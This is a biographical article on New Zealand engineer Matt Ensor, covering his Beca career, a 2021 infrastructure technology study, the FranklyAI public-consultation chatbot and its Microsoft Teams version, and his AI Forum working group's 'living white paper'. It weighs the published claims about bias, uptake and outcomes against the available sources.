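# Matt Ensor: Beca engineer, founder of FranklyAI and chair of the AI Forum New Zealand's generative AI working group

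## Engineering and management career at Beca

Matt Ensor is a New Zealand civil engineer who spent most of his career at Beca, an engineering and advisory consultancy, where he moved from transport planning into artificial intelligence (AI). He founded FranklyAI, an AI startup inside Beca, and since July 2024 he has trained organisations through his own company, Kia Ora AI. He chairs the working group on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) at the AI Forum of New Zealand, a non-profit membership body. He has both advised government on AI and built AI products. In May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he co-wrote a study for New Zealand's infrastructure agency. He dates the founding of FranklyAI to the same month.

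Arthur Gray founded Beca in Auckland in 1920, after returning from the First World War. The firm is now named after George Beca, who joined the partnership in the early 1950s and led it for many years. It is employee-owned and has more than 4,300 staff in 25 offices across the Asia-Pacific region. Beca is best known for earthquake engineering. It engineered the South Rangitikei Viaduct, a railway bridge completed in 1981 whose piers can lift up to 13 centimetres off their foundations in an earthquake. Ensor instead worked in transport and advised clients.

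### Posts and education

The fullest chronology comes from the CV that Ensor published in 2024, when he was looking for board appointments. It gives exact dates for his senior posts, but the assessments of his performance in them are his own and include few figures.

Ensor joined Beca as a civil engineer in 1989 and completed an honours degree in civil engineering at the University of Auckland in 1990. In 1996 he left for New Zealand's defence ministry, where his jobs over four years included managing the defence planning system. While there he gained a certificate in social science from Massey University. He spent 2001 as a banqueting chef at Icon, a restaurant at Te Papa, the national museum in Wellington. He returned to Beca in 2002 as a transportation engineer and became its manager of transport advisory two years later.

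From April 2008 to March 2013 he was a general manager. By his account, he expanded a local business into a national one, beat its profitability targets and concentrated on new technology for the transport market. He also won a Prime Minister's Business Scholarship, which paid for an advanced management programme at the INSEAD business school in France in 2012.

He was then a business director from April 2013 to June 2024. Ensor describes the job as one of technical expertise and client relationships, with some work on the firm's own strategy. In one project he compared the cost of sending work to cheaper remote offices with the cost of growing locally. He says this analysis, which exposed the costs of the remote model, significantly influenced how Beca now shares work around the world, but he is the only source for that claim. His job title is better documented, since slides by Ensor (2018)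 on using AI to engage people with transport plans list him as "Business Director – Advisory". For his last three years in the role he also ran FranklyAI.

### Smart cities

According to his CV, Ensor led the development of Beca's smart cities services and their brand between 2016 and 2018. A smart city is one where roads, pipes, buildings and other assets are run using sensors and data.

A second account comes from inSight, which hosted a public talk he gave on future technology and towns. Its undated notice describes him as a Beca business director who applied smart city technology to infrastructure and the operation of assets, and calls him "a recognised leader" in the field. inSight also thanked Beca for supporting the event, so the notice is weak evidence of his standing among people who did not work with him, though it is decent evidence that he spoke in public for this line of work.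 Neither account names a city, a client or an installed system, so it is hard to judge how much work the smart cities business did.

In their 2021 study, Ensor and his co-authors called this kind of technology "infratech", the combination of digital technology with physical infrastructure. Their examples include sensors around a transport hub that help its operators redirect crowds at busy times, sensors in train tunnels that inform maintenance decisions, and motorway systems that manage traffic flow.

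### The 2021 study of technology and infrastructure

The New Zealand Infrastructure Commission, Te Waihanga, is the public body that advises the government on infrastructure. While preparing a 30-year strategy, it hired Beca and a smaller firm, Polis Consulting Group, to examine how technology might change the sector. Kieran Brown and David Cunliffe of Polis wrote the resulting report, *Preparing for Technological Change in the Infrastructure Sector* (31 May 2021), with Ensor and Jerry Khoo of Beca. John Blyth of Beca served as "navigator", responsible for bringing Te Ao Māori, the Māori world view, into the analysis. The four authors are credited jointly for the whole report, so none of its conclusions can be attributed to Ensor alone.

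Their remit covered waste, water, energy, telecommunications, transport, health and education. They interviewed 16 subject experts, consulted ministries, Auckland Council, construction leaders and Beca's own specialists, and tested draft recommendations at a workshop with people from the sectors and from central and local government. They thank more than fifty experts in all for contributing. They also compared New Zealand with seven other places, including Finland, Ireland and Singapore. New Zealand had slipped from 10th in 2016 to 22nd of 63 countries in an annual ranking of digital competitiveness, and they judged its infrastructure sector to be behind its international peers.

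For the technology itself, Brown and colleagues drew on existing research, notably from the G20's Global Infrastructure Hub, and picked out 22 technologies likely to affect infrastructure within three decades. They sorted these into six groups borrowed from the World Bank and recorded for each one its maturity, its likely timing, the obstacles to its adoption and the stages of an asset's life at which it would matter. Four technologies and one theme stood out across every sector:

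- AI
- the internet of things, meaning networks of connected sensors and devices
- digital twins, which are virtual counterparts of physical assets kept up to date with real data
- augmented and virtual reality, for delivering services at a distance
- cyber security, the theme that accompanies the other four

The paper included AI partly because it is useful in so many settings. According to the paper, AI would raise productivity, optimise how operators run their networks, predict when equipment needs maintenance and tailor services to individuals. It could also draw conclusions from the data that infrastructure produces in greater amounts every year. The paper also argued that no significant technology decarbonises infrastructure by itself, and that the gains come from running assets better, for which AI and the internet of things are the main tools.

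The paper justified the impact ratings in this ranking mainly with current examples of each technology in use, and it identified the key technologies for each sector by how often they recurred in those examples. That method is good at finding widely applicable technologies, but it does not measure the size of their benefits. The two full case studies concern digital twins and remote health care, and neither is devoted to AI. Beca also had an interest in the outcome, since it sold digital services to the sector under review. The paper was fairly candid about its limits, noting that forecasters often overestimate the short-run effects of new technology and asking readers to treat its recommendations as "hypotheses that warrant further consideration".

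Several of the seven main recommendations involve AI. One was for the government to try AI on real services by designing and launching "innovative use-cases for AI in infrastructure", with transport and health as the first candidates. The authors had found that financial obstacles, more often than technical ones, kept proven technology out of the market.

The other was a new national digital strategy that would include "anticipatory regulation" of emerging technology, especially AI, in which lawmakers prepare rules before a technology is in wide use. In their chapter on digital regulation, Brown and colleagues complained that New Zealand law adapts slowly, that gaps open as new ways of working spread, and that firms cannot tell whether or when regulation will come. They added that officials who lack the expertise to judge a new solution tend to rely on precedent, which stifles innovation.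 They proposed making rules faster and openly deciding not to regulate where existing law is good enough.

For AI, they drew on rules that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, a month before the study appeared, which were graded by the risk to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. They held that New Zealanders faced the same risks, and that AI in critical infrastructure such as transport could endanger life and health. They also repeated the Commission's argument that regulation would give people the confidence to use AI and encourage businesses to develop it. They made the case tentatively, writing that AI would need significant regulatory attention and "potentially" anticipatory rules. The chapter contains no draft rules, no list of high-risk uses for New Zealand and no proposal for who should enforce the rules.

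In his CV, Ensor summarises the study as "highlighting AI as a key technology". The study did highlight AI, but alongside four other items, and digital twins and open data received at least as much attention in its recommendations.

### What the Infrastructure Commission took up

The New Zealand Infrastructure Commission published *Preparing for technological change in the infrastructure sector* on its website with a short summary. The study's main recommendations include AI use cases, digital twins, digital consenting, open data and a decarbonisation fund, but not anticipatory regulation.

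A year later came the strategy itself, and here the influence of the study is unusually easy to trace. The New Zealand Infrastructure Commission's *New Zealand Infrastructure Strategy* (2022) contains 68 recommendations, each with a code for the documents that shaped it, and a closing list of works that the commission had found "particularly useful". The Beca and Polis study is on that list. It is also the only document cited for four of the recommendations:

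| No. | Recommendation | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Reduce the barriers to and costs of infrastructure services, chiefly through a national digital strategy | 2022–2026 |
| 61 | Spread existing technologies through the sector | 2022–2026 |
| 62 | Adopt open data and common standards | 2022–2031 |
| 63 | Speed up digitalisation, including digital twins and AI use cases | 2027–2031 |

Recommendation 63 is the clearest case, because the commission asked the government to "fund and launch" a series of AI-powered use cases across infrastructure sectors, which is close to the study's wording but adds funding. For the other three recommendations, the study was one of several sources. People who made submissions on the strategy had also called for a national digital strategy, and the commission found clear support among them for open data.

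Other proposals were softened or left out. *Accelerating technology use*, the technology chapter of the New Zealand Infrastructure Commission's strategy, calls for legal frameworks to "keep pace" with new technologies and for regulators to review technical standards regularly. Neither the chapter nor the recommendation on a digital strategy, which deals with privacy and trust in general terms, has an equivalent of the study's call for AI rules in advance. The decarbonisation fund is not among the 68 recommendations. The commission also emphasised existing technology and saw "limited need" for risky investment at the cutting edge. The study had made a similar point about proven technology, but the commission's emphasis put AI in the latest of the four periods.

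Adoption by the commission did not commit ministers to anything. Michelle McCormick, policy director of the industry body Infrastructure New Zealand, reported that the government supported 58 of the 68 recommendations, but that total alone does not show what happened to the AI use cases. In *New Zealand Infrastructure Strategy Recommendations*, an online version of the list, the New Zealand Infrastructure Commission reports progress on many of the recommendations and still schedules the use cases for 2027 to 2031.

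A successor document, the National Infrastructure Plan, builds on the 2022 recommendations. According to Scoop's *Plan Sets Path For New Zealand's Infrastructure Over The Next 30 Years* (2026), the infrastructure minister received it on 22 December 2025 and was due to table it in Parliament on 17 February 2026. In its submission on the draft, the AI Forum (2025) argued that the plan underplayed what AI and digital infrastructure could do, and asked for portfolios of use cases and pilots across sectors, much as Ensor and his co-authors had done four years earlier. The submission came from the Forum's working group for architecture, engineering and construction, not the generative AI group that Ensor chairs.

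## From public consultation to FranklyAI

Ensor came to AI through a problem in his own field: most people never respond when planners consult them. His paper *Transport Planning in a Technology Ecosystem* proposed reaching them with chatbots. The paper is undated, but it describes European privacy rules due in May 2018 as upcoming, so he probably finished it in 2017 or early 2018.

### Why a transport planner wanted a chatbot

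Ensor started from the work of F. W. Geels, a researcher who had studied how cars replaced horses in the United States. In Geels's model, new technologies begin in niches, surrounded by a "regime" of established rules, funding, companies and habits that allows gradual improvement but resists upheaval. A technology spreads beyond its niche only when a change in public mood or politics unsettles the regime. For more than two decades, cars were used for touring and promenading, and as racing toys for the wealthy. They spread beyond these uses once the public had turned against horse-drawn carriages and electric trams.

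Ensor's counterexample was the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter launched in 2001. Its inventor expected it to replace the car as the car had replaced the horse, but people thought its riders looked silly, and it never became common. Electric bicycles sold well because they were close to something people already accepted.

Ensor concluded that driverless cars would also have to wait for public opinion, and that planners could not bring about such a change through technical analysis alone. They needed an engaged public, which they did not have. He wrote that people check whether a transport plan will harm them and lose interest if it will not. Consultation therefore reaches mainly those directly affected, while a "silent majority" is neither for nor against.

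Ensor himself made the link from Geels's work to public consultation, and it is the weakest part of the argument, because people who take an interest in a plan may well reject it. He also wanted planners to remain objective specialists, but wrote that transformation "requires creating instability" in the existing system, and he did not explain how one person could do both.

His remedy was "hyperlocal" engagement, which means talking to people about matters close to their homes and interests. It had four steps:

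1. **Open data.** Companies and public bodies share data, within privacy law, so that planners can find the local issues that matter to particular people.
2. **Local messages.** A trusted go-between, such as the neighbourhood website Neighbourly, contacts those people. Ensor cited a survey in which only 12% of people said they would trust their local council.
3. **Listening.** A chatbot talks to whoever replies and asks about the reasons behind their views.
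4. **Local response.** The council reports back on the issues each person raised and keeps the conversation going.

In Ensor's example, someone who fishes and lives within 20 kilometres of a proposed boat ramp gets an email about it. This works only if somebody holds a profile showing that the person fishes. Ensor acknowledged that such data worried many people but expected privacy law to deal with it.

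For the listening step, Ensor cited a chatbot that the government of Jersey, in the Channel Islands, had been using since June 2017 to consult residents on Facebook Messenger. Apptivism, a London startup, built it. Officials chose a topic and wrote the questions, and residents could check facts from several sources as they answered. Ensor reported that 78% of users completed the chat, 68% came back and 50% shared it with friends. These rates are high, but they cover only people who had chosen to start a chat. Ensor gave no number of users and no comparison with an ordinary survey, so the figures cannot show that the chatbot reached people who would otherwise have stayed silent.

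On 12 November 2018, Ensor presented a design for a consultation chatbot to the transport group TRAFINZ in *Engaging the Silent Majority (finally)* (Ensor, 2018). He proposed starting by letting people complain about the traffic, which they already like doing. The chatbot would ask open questions, then more specific ones, and people could stay anonymous. Those who agreed to further contact would later hear about relevant projects. He argued that retailers had already shown AI could make conversations personal on a large scale without the usual cost. The slide showing the conversation flow was labelled "Commercial in Confidence", so Beca probably already saw the design as a potential product.

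### How Frankly worked

The product is older than the startup. In Microsoft's *Teams integration takes FranklyAI SaaS platform global*, Ensor recalls that Beca considered in 2018 which technologies would change its work. It chose natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to interpret and produce human language, as one of the two most significant. By February 2020, Beca's *Artificial intelligence* (2020) was promoting an agent called Frankly, which some of the firm's key clients were piloting. Yet Ensor's CV dates FranklyAI from May 2021. A biography from ITS New Zealand says 2020, and one from academyEX says 2021. The likeliest explanation is that Beca set the existing product up as a startup in May 2021.

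At first Beca sold the service as "Beca.ai engagement", with Frankly as the part that talked to the public. Ensor built it on base tools from Microsoft and on IBM's Watson, which he trained for each client. He told ACE New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence in engineering* that he had once assumed he would have to retrain as a developer, until tools appeared that people could use without coding.

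Beca's *Artificial Intelligence Public Engagement and Consultation*, a 2020 brochure, describes the process. A job began with a workshop, where the client decided what it wanted to learn, which questions and languages to use, and what name and manner the agent should have. Beca tested the agent, put it online and kept training it as conversations came in. The agent could stay online for months or years.

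A member of the public started the conversation, and Frankly asked several open questions. It then asked about what the person had raised and what the client needed to know. The person could ask for more information or escalate a concern at any time, and could agree to be contacted again. Ensor described this as letting the person lead, which was true of the opening, though the client's questions also shaped what followed. He found that most people preferred typing to the telephone because they had time to think and could delete what they had written.

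Software and human moderators then removed profanity and irrelevant exchanges from the transcripts. NLP sorted the rest by issue, place and feeling, and a dashboard displayed the results. A council could see which issue worried people most that week, in which part of the region, and whether feeling about it was rising or falling.

Upton and Ensor, writing for a local government magazine, contrasted this with surveys that force people down a fixed path. A fixed path is useful because everyone answers the same questions and a council can count the answers. Ensor conceded part of this point in later slides, *AI to help us reach our transport aspirations*, which listed "Not all questions will get asked" among the challenges of the method.

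### Tala and the agents in other languages

The best-documented trial is the Talanoa Project of 2020, in which Beca tested a Samoan-speaking agent called Tala. In *Chatbot ‘Tala’ becomes first artificial intelligence agent to speak Samoan*, Fai’ai credits the idea to Luke Fitzpatrick, a Beca intern of Samoan heritage. Callaghan Innovation, the government's innovation agency, paid part of the cost. According to IBM's *Samoan AI-based virtual agent piloted to ease public consultation barriers* (2020), eight interns and more than 500 Beca staff helped train the agent. Beca had given the same numbers for Frankly three months earlier, so both were probably trained in a single effort.

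Tala ran on Watson Assistant, IBM's software for building chatbots. It asked a few dozen Samoan speakers about their local community facilities, and the team interviewed all of them afterwards. Software translated their answers into English, often badly, but Watson could usually interpret them well enough to continue the conversation. Getting the tone right was harder. Samoan has formal and casual forms, and Tala had to be respectful enough for elders without sounding stiff to younger people, who increasingly preferred the casual form. Ensor told Fai’ai that appropriate language had mattered more than accurate translation.

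People generally enjoyed using their first language and found that it made the conversation less daunting. Ensor called the response "overwhelmingly positive" in RNZ's *Meet 'Tala' the articial intelligence agent that speaks Samoan* (2020). The testers included elders, law students, psychologists and sociologists. RNZ gives their ages as 19 to 77, but *The Talanoa Project*, Ensor's poster about the trial, gives 17 to 70.

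On the poster Ensor also wrote that the team had "proved" AI to be a cost-effective, appropriate and welcome way for Samoans to give feedback. The trial supports the claim that it was welcome, at least among those who took part, but there was no comparison group and none of the accounts includes a cost. Because the team asked its testers to take part, the trial could not show whether people who normally ignore consultations would start a conversation unprompted. IBM's New Zealand manager more cautiously called Tala "a promising first step".

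The team worked differently for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Beca's conference abstract *Atamai Hangahanga* says that the firm began using an agent of that name in 2021. The agent's technical lead, Punahamoa Walker of the Whakatōhea iwi (tribe), explains in the abstract that registered translators wrote its Māori, without machine translation, and that people could switch between Māori and English as they talked. He told Te Ao Māori News (*Māori tech developer has answers in many languages*, 2022) that the team was experimenting with changing the agent's dialect mid-conversation, once a person had given their whakapapa, or genealogy.

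Walker was frank about the weaknesses of large language models (LLMs), which would soon become central to the product. LLMs are AI models trained on very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. He found their Māori "quite unnatural" and their coverage of Māori information limited. He also worried about data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about themselves, because control is hard to regain once lost.

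By 2022 Frankly could also converse in Mandarin and Torres Strait Creole. Ensor says in his CV that he led the development of the first indigenous conversational AI for Māori, Pasifika and Australian Aboriginal languages. IBM supports a much narrower claim, that Tala was New Zealand's first use of Watson Assistant for public consultation in a language other than English.

### What councils got from it

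Hamilton City Council used Frankly in 2021 to collect views on its draft ten-year plan. Natalie Palmer, the council's communication and engagement manager, told Inside Government that many people didn't have time to fill in a formal submission, let alone speak at a council meeting. The council and Beca trained the agent, and the council put it on its website.

The consultation drew 5,690 submissions, the most the city had ever received on its proposals, according to Inside Government's *Record number of public submissions for Hamilton budget*. The article gives no figure for submissions made through Frankly, so the agent's contribution to the record is unclear. The council had also translated its documents and submission form into the city's most common languages and accepted submissions in New Zealand Sign Language. The plan also gave people reasons to respond, since councillors settled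 on an average rates rise of 8.9% a year.

Auckland Council's consultation on Te Whau Pathway produced figures for Frankly alone. The council asked residents about the design of the unbuilt sections and where to put areas for play and rest. They could comment on an online map made by the company Social Pinpoint or talk to Frankly, including in Mandarin. Social Pinpoint's *Capturing Conversations with Auckland Council and FranklyAI* reports that in two weeks Frankly held 100 conversations, about twice the 47 comments left on the map. Social Pinpoint had a commercial interest in the result, and it did not report how long the conversations lasted, how many were in Mandarin or whether they led the council to change the design.

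### The claim that Frankly has no bias

Ensor told ACE New Zealand that Frankly "has no preconceived ideas or bias like a human might have". Engineers Australia (2022) also promised analysis through an "unbiased lens" when it advertised a webinar on FranklyAI.

Research on language models contradicts this. In *Debiasing large language models*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and Keegan (2024) explain that these models take on stereotypes from their training data, and that design choices and users can add more. They cite tests of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. When researchers gave it prompts about occupations, 83% led to text with male identifiers. Other researchers found that it associated Muslims with violence more than it did other religious groups.

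Microsoft reports that FranklyAI used GPT-3 before moving to a newer model, so these findings are directly relevant to the GPT-3 version. They are less relevant to the 2020 agent, which ran on other tools, but bias could still enter that agent in several ways. Clients chose some of the questions, moderators decided which exchanges were irrelevant, and software scored people's feelings, in Tala's case from a poor English translation. Ensor said in February 2020 that a diverse group of trainers makes for better AI because each person brings "a unique perspective and conversational style", but trainers' perspectives can also skew an agent.

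Beca made the weaker claim in its brochure that the tool was designed to "help eliminate / reduce" bias by being accessible to more people. This claim is about who gets heard, and it is plausible. A council could test it by comparing the people who talk to Frankly with those who fill in the form. It could test the analysis by entering the same comments in Samoan and English and checking whether the scores match. The published accounts of Tala, Hamilton and Te Whau include neither comparison. Yogarajan and colleagues point out that most research on bias in language models concerns the United States and Europe. In New Zealand, bias against Māori or Pacific people, whom Frankly was supposed to bring in, could therefore easily go unnoticed.

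### The move to Microsoft Teams

Until 2023, Ensor kept meeting customers who had used bad chatbots and expected little from his. ChatGPT and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI changed that. He told Microsoft that from the start of that year "there was no hard-selling required".

In March 2023 his team began piloting a version of FranklyAI inside Microsoft Teams, using OpenAI's new GPT-4 model. It went on sale in the Teams store in May. Frankly had asked the public questions on behalf of councils, but the Teams version helped office staff with their own work. At Beca it rewrote multi-author documents in the firm's house style, suggested changes to staff CVs for each bid, and let people practise dealing with stakeholders. Mace (2023), in *FranklyAI secures coveted Microsoft Teams integration*, called it a "workplace personal assistant".

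FranklyAI's selling point was the control it gave employers, who wanted their staff to have GPT-4 without exposing confidential information. Employers could limit uses they considered high-risk and review a stored audit trail of what staff did with the AI. FranklyAI also had a "master off-switch" that stopped the logging but left the AI running. Microsoft presented the switch as a benefit for highly sensitive industries. Turning off the log increases confidentiality, but the employer can then no longer check how its staff used the AI.

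According to Microsoft, 800 organisations were using the Teams version within two months, mostly in the United States and Europe. Beca's own staff had sent more than 100,000 messages through it. Ensor attributed the uptake to Teams, saying that very few people would have used the same AI in an ordinary chat window.

Meanwhile, the consultation work continued. Ensor's later slides include a demonstration called safestreets.chat, in which a generative AI agent discussed road safety with the public. A model identified four themes in the transcripts, including support for speed tables (raised sections of road that slow traffic) and worries about parking and drainage. It also flagged one comment as a possible threat. When asked what to do next, it recommended a safety assessment of the proposed sites. This went beyond summarising public opinion to advising on policy, and a council would need to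 check the advice separately.

A second example comes from IBM's *Filtering the AI conversation*, a marketing case study from December 2023. In two weeks, IBM and FranklyAI built a trial system that sorted transcripts of AI Forum discussions by topic and speaker and used an LLM to answer questions about them. About 100 Forum members used it to produce a white paper. IBM claims a reduction of more than 90% in reporting time but gives no hours for either method and no measure of accuracy. The case study also describes the Forum, a membership body, as a place where government agencies convene, so its details need checking. It does show that seven months after the Teams launch, FranklyAI was still developing its original idea of gathering many people's views and condensing them.

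### Money, users and what became of it

The financial figures all come from Ensor's CV. He raised more than NZ$2 million from Beca, aiming to replace the online survey tool SurveyMonkey, and "achieved the first NZ$1M of revenue". He does not say how long that took or what the business cost to run, so the figures do not show whether Beca got its money back.

Ensor says over 3,000 organisations have access through Teams, while academyEX puts the number at over 2,500. Either figure is possible, given that 800 organisations had access in the first two months. But NZ$1 million in revenue spread over 3,000 organisations is about NZ$330 each, even if none of it came from consultation work. Unless revenue went well above NZ$1 million, most of those organisations paid little or nothing. Ensor also calls the app one of Microsoft's best-selling Teams apps of 2023, but Microsoft does not mention this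 in its own account of the launch.

Ensor left Beca in June 2024, but the company kept using FranklyAI, at least internally. Beca's *Annual Report FY25* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025, lists FranklyAI and Microsoft Copilot as the two generative AI toolsets approved for staff. An AI Centre of Excellence, set up in 2024, trained people to use them. It is unclear whether Beca continued to sell FranklyAI to other organisations. The digital product it was promoting to clients by then was BEYON, a digital twin platform whose use grew fourfold during the year.

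Whyte (2026), in *CEO Amelia Linzey on Beca's 15-year AI journey*, quotes Beca's chief executive, Amelia Linzey, as saying that the firm has applied machine learning for 15 years and has been testing "our own large language model AI tool for over seven years". The article mentions neither FranklyAI nor Ensor, but she very probably means Frankly, because the testing would have started no later than the first half of 2019, between Ensor's TRAFINZ talk and the first Frankly pilots. If so, "large language model" overstates what the tool was in its early years, when it ran on Watson and Microsoft's tools, and "our own" describes the training and design better than the underlying models. Linzey estimates that about 75% of Beca's staff now actively use the firm's AI tools.

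## Chairing the AI Forum's generative AI working group

While running FranklyAI, Ensor also volunteered at the AI Forum as chair of its working group on LLMs. Other people chaired the Forum itself throughout that time.

### The Forum and its chairs

The Forum had about 185 members in May 2024, according to AI Forum NZ's *Member's Update* (2024). AI Forum NZ's *Member's Update* (2025) gives a total of 255 in June 2025, of which 75% were businesses, 12% individuals and non-governmental organisations, 8% government bodies and 5% academic institutions. A newer, undated profile by AI Forum NZ puts the total at more than 280. *New Zealand's state of play*, by the business ministry MBIE, calls the Forum the country's "leading AI peak body", meaning the association that speaks for the industry. The Forum promotes the economic opportunities of AI, advises on its risks and tries to help society adapt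 to it.

An elected Executive Council sets the Forum's direction and oversees it as a board. AI Forum NZ (2025) explained the election rules in its September call for candidates. Each member organisation has one vote, whatever its size. Seats are divided into categories, such as major companies, small firms and start-ups, education, and the Forum's Māori advisory panel, and candidates must come from a member organisation in the category they want to represent. Terms normally last two years.

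Council members also join working groups as the Council's representatives, but a group's chair does not need a Council seat. In November 2024, Colby Raley of Microsoft, who chaired the AI governance group, had a seat, but Ensor and Tom Maasland, who chaired the AI Blueprint group, did not. After an earlier election with 19 candidates, AI Forum NZ had suggested its planned working groups to the unsuccessful candidates as another way to lead.

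Megan Tapsell, a head of technology at ANZ bank, became the Forum's chair in December 2019. Her predecessor, Stu Christie, stepped aside because of other business commitments, according to AI Forum NZ's *Trio of NZ business women leading AI in NZ*. Tapsell was still chair on 14 November 2024, the date of AI Forum NZ's *Member's Update* (2024). On 25 February 2025, AI Forum NZ (2025) announced Mahsa McCauley, an AI researcher at Auckland University of Technology, as its new deputy chair. *Dr Mahsa McCauley*, a speaker page by the software company ServiceNow for an event in the third quarter of 2025, lists her as chair, so she probably took over between late February and the end of September that year.

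McCauley was still chair on 12 May 2026, when AI Forum NZ listed its Council in the presentation *AI and our Human world* (2026). She had also contributed to Ensor's working group.

Ensor's position as chair is well documented from 2023. Late that year AI Forum NZ (2023) told members that he was "continuing to Chair our LLM work", so he must have started earlier. The Forum listed him under FranklyAI in May 2024 and under Kia Ora AI by August (AI Forum NZ, *Member's Update*, 2024), so he kept the post when he left Beca. The group's name changed gradually from "Large Language Models" to "LLMs / Gen AI" and then "Gen AI", though the Forum's website menu still had the original name in 2026.

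There is no sign that he ever sat on the Council. He is missing from its membership lists of November 2024 and May 2026, and from the new members that the Forum announced in late 2023 and February 2025. The Institute of Directors describes his governance roles in aged care, the arts and technology in its undated profile *Matt Ensor*, but the only Forum post it mentions is the working group. These sources do not cover every year, though such a profile would normally include a Council seat. The confusion may come from the title the Forum gave him in December 2023, "Chair/Workstream Lead, AI Forum NZ LLM Working Group", which is easy to shorten wrongly.

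It is less certain whether he still chairs the group. The latest dated evidence that he does is the Forum's update of 27 June 2025. In February 2026, the Forum's executive director wrote in *Unlocking conversations shaping AI in Aotearoa* that the Forum was "rejuvenating" its working groups (Newman, 2026). The May 2026 presentation lists the generative AI group but not its chair. The Institute of Directors describes him as chair in the present tense, but its description is undated.

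### Why the group chose a living white paper

The Forum formed the group to write a white paper on LLMs and generative AI in New Zealand. On the group's web page, the Forum promises an overview of the benefits, challenges and governance of these models, including privacy, security, bias and ethics, and their uses in health care, education and law. The group was also to make sure that Te Ao Māori was part of how New Zealand governs AI, and to advise the Forum's AI governance group on frameworks and tools. It had a more promotional aim as well, to "open the eyes of New Zealanders" who wanted to try the available tools.

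The group originally planned to publish a white paper, ethical guidelines with an explicit focus on Māori language and culture, and case studies of LLMs in use in New Zealand. But in its updates from May 2024 to June 2025, the Forum reported only the white paper and a podcast series as the group's work. The guidelines and case studies may have become part of the paper, or the group may have dropped them. By May 2026 the Forum described the group's job as "telling the stories of Gen AI in NZ", which is close to the idea behind the case studies.

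The web page lists 33 contributors and reviewers, including academics and three people marked as Council members. The Forum does not say who worked on which chapter, so it is impossible to tell how much of the content Ensor wrote. According to the sources, he led the group that gathered it.

AI Forum NZ explained in *Launch* (2023), its notice for the first public demonstration, that the group had avoided a traditional white paper because it would be "out of date the moment we crossed the final T". The group would instead build a library that it could update and that readers could question. The Forum also liked the idea of using generative AI to explain generative AI. This made the paper a demonstration of the technology as well as a guide to it, so accurate answers mattered more.

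### The IBM prototype

The group launched a prototype, built with IBM's AI and data platform watsonx, at a free one-hour webinar on 12 December 2023. People could put questions to the prototype afterwards. Ensor spoke at the webinar alongside Ming Cheuk of the AI company ElementX, Ian Watson of the University of Auckland, Madeline Newman, and Maggie Koussa of FranklyAI, who led one of the group's workstreams.

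IBM's case study of FranklyAI's work with the Forum dates from the same month and almost certainly concerns the same project. In both accounts, a proof of concept built on watsonx answers questions about material from the Forum, and the purpose is to produce a white paper. The accounts differ mainly on what the prototype had achieved. IBM said Forum members had used it to generate a white paper, but the Forum told people invited to the launch that the paper was still in development. The Forum's version is more credible because the Forum was the publisher and kept working on the paper for at least another eighteen months. IBM may have counted the prototype's answers as the paper.

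According to IBM, the prototype took in related research papers as well as the transcripts, and IBM's document search service, Watson Discovery, sorted them. When a reader typed a question into a chatbot, an LLM on watsonx wrote a short answer from the collected material.

This resembles retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to an LLM along with the question. The answer then depends more on those documents and less on the model's training. This reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them, because the model can still misinterpret a document or make up information missing from it.

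IBM's claimed saving in reporting time is weak evidence about the white paper as a whole. IBM's only comparison is a remark that writing by committee could "conceivably take months or more". The project produced only a proof of concept, and most of the work of making it usable by the public came later.

Ensor chaired the group that adopted the prototype while he was chief executive of FranklyAI, an IBM customer that helped build it. FranklyAI also got some publicity from the project, since IBM quoted Ensor praising watsonx in its marketing. But the Forum was open about the connection. It named his and Koussa's employer in the launch notice and listed FranklyAI and IBM watsonx among the event's 15 supporters. Such overlaps are common in a body that relies on industry volunteers, as Raley's role shows. Neither the Forum nor IBM explains how the group chose its supplier, but their accounts contain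 no sign of impropriety. The group also gave the next version to a different company while the Forum still listed Ensor under FranklyAI, so he did not keep the work for his own firm.

### The SupaHuman pilot and the public release

That company, SupaHuman AI, built the new version on Google technology. The group presented it on 22 May 2024 at Deloitte's offices in Auckland, with a live demonstration and a panel discussion about its potential impact. The Forum did not say in its updates why the group had moved away from IBM.

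The IBM prototype gave short answers, but the SupaHuman version was supposed to write a whole report to suit each reader. It drew on a fixed collection of material that the working group had gathered, with 20 chapters on different sectors, and on other "trusted sources". In its notice for the May event, AI Forum NZ described a paper that "regenerates using up-to-date information whenever it's requested".

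It reached the public at least nine months later than planned. In May 2024 the Forum called it a "full working model", but by August it had added the word "pilot" and scheduled a public release for September. In November it moved the release to late 2024 or early 2025. Its February 2025 newsletter still grouped the paper with the Forum's prototypes, and in June 2025 the Forum planned to put out an "informative" podcast series first and release the paper later that year. In May 2026 the Forum described the paper as "available now", but did not give a release date or say whether SupaHuman's system still ran it. The delay is a poor result for a project meant to outpace conventional publishing, even allowing for its use of volunteers to supply the content.

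### Can it stay up to date?

The Forum's boldest claim, repeated in all three of its 2024 updates, is that the report will never be out of date. Regenerating the report changes its wording, but its facts are only as recent as the chapters and outside sources that the system can reach. A chapter written in early 2024 still describes the models of that time after the software rewrites it. Someone has to keep revising the chapters, and the Forum does not say who does this or how often. It also does not name the trusted sources or explain how the system chooses between a chapter and a newer source that contradicts it.

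Tailored reports are also harder to review and cite. Everyone who opens an ordinary white paper sees the same text, which reviewers can check once and others can cite. The group's reviewers could approve the living paper's chapters, but an LLM might then use them to write two readers different reports on the same subject, and no reviewer would have seen either. This matters most for the legal and ethical guidance, where a missing qualification can change the advice.

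A curated library would help most with New Zealand subjects, which general-purpose models tend to know least about. Punahamoa Walker had found this while working on Beca's Māori-language agent. The group could draw on Karaitiana Taiuru, a contributor who later chaired the Forum's Māori advisory panel. But putting Māori material into a system that runs on an overseas company's technology raises Walker's concern about who controls the data. The advisory panel discussed the opportunities and risks of LLMs for Māori language, data and culture at a public event in September 2024, though the Forum does not say whether this led to changes in the white paper.

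There are no published figures on how many people have used the SupaHuman version, what they asked or how often its answers were right. IBM's figure of about 100 users applies only to the prototype. The Forum does measure some of its other work, counting more than 320 participants in its 2024 hackathon festival and reporting approval ratings above 75% for its annual summit. The SupaHuman version's accuracy would not be hard to test. The contributors could ask questions that their own chapters answer, mark the resulting reports for errors and omissions, and repeat the test whenever the group changed the material or the model.

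## Teaching and public views on AI since 2023

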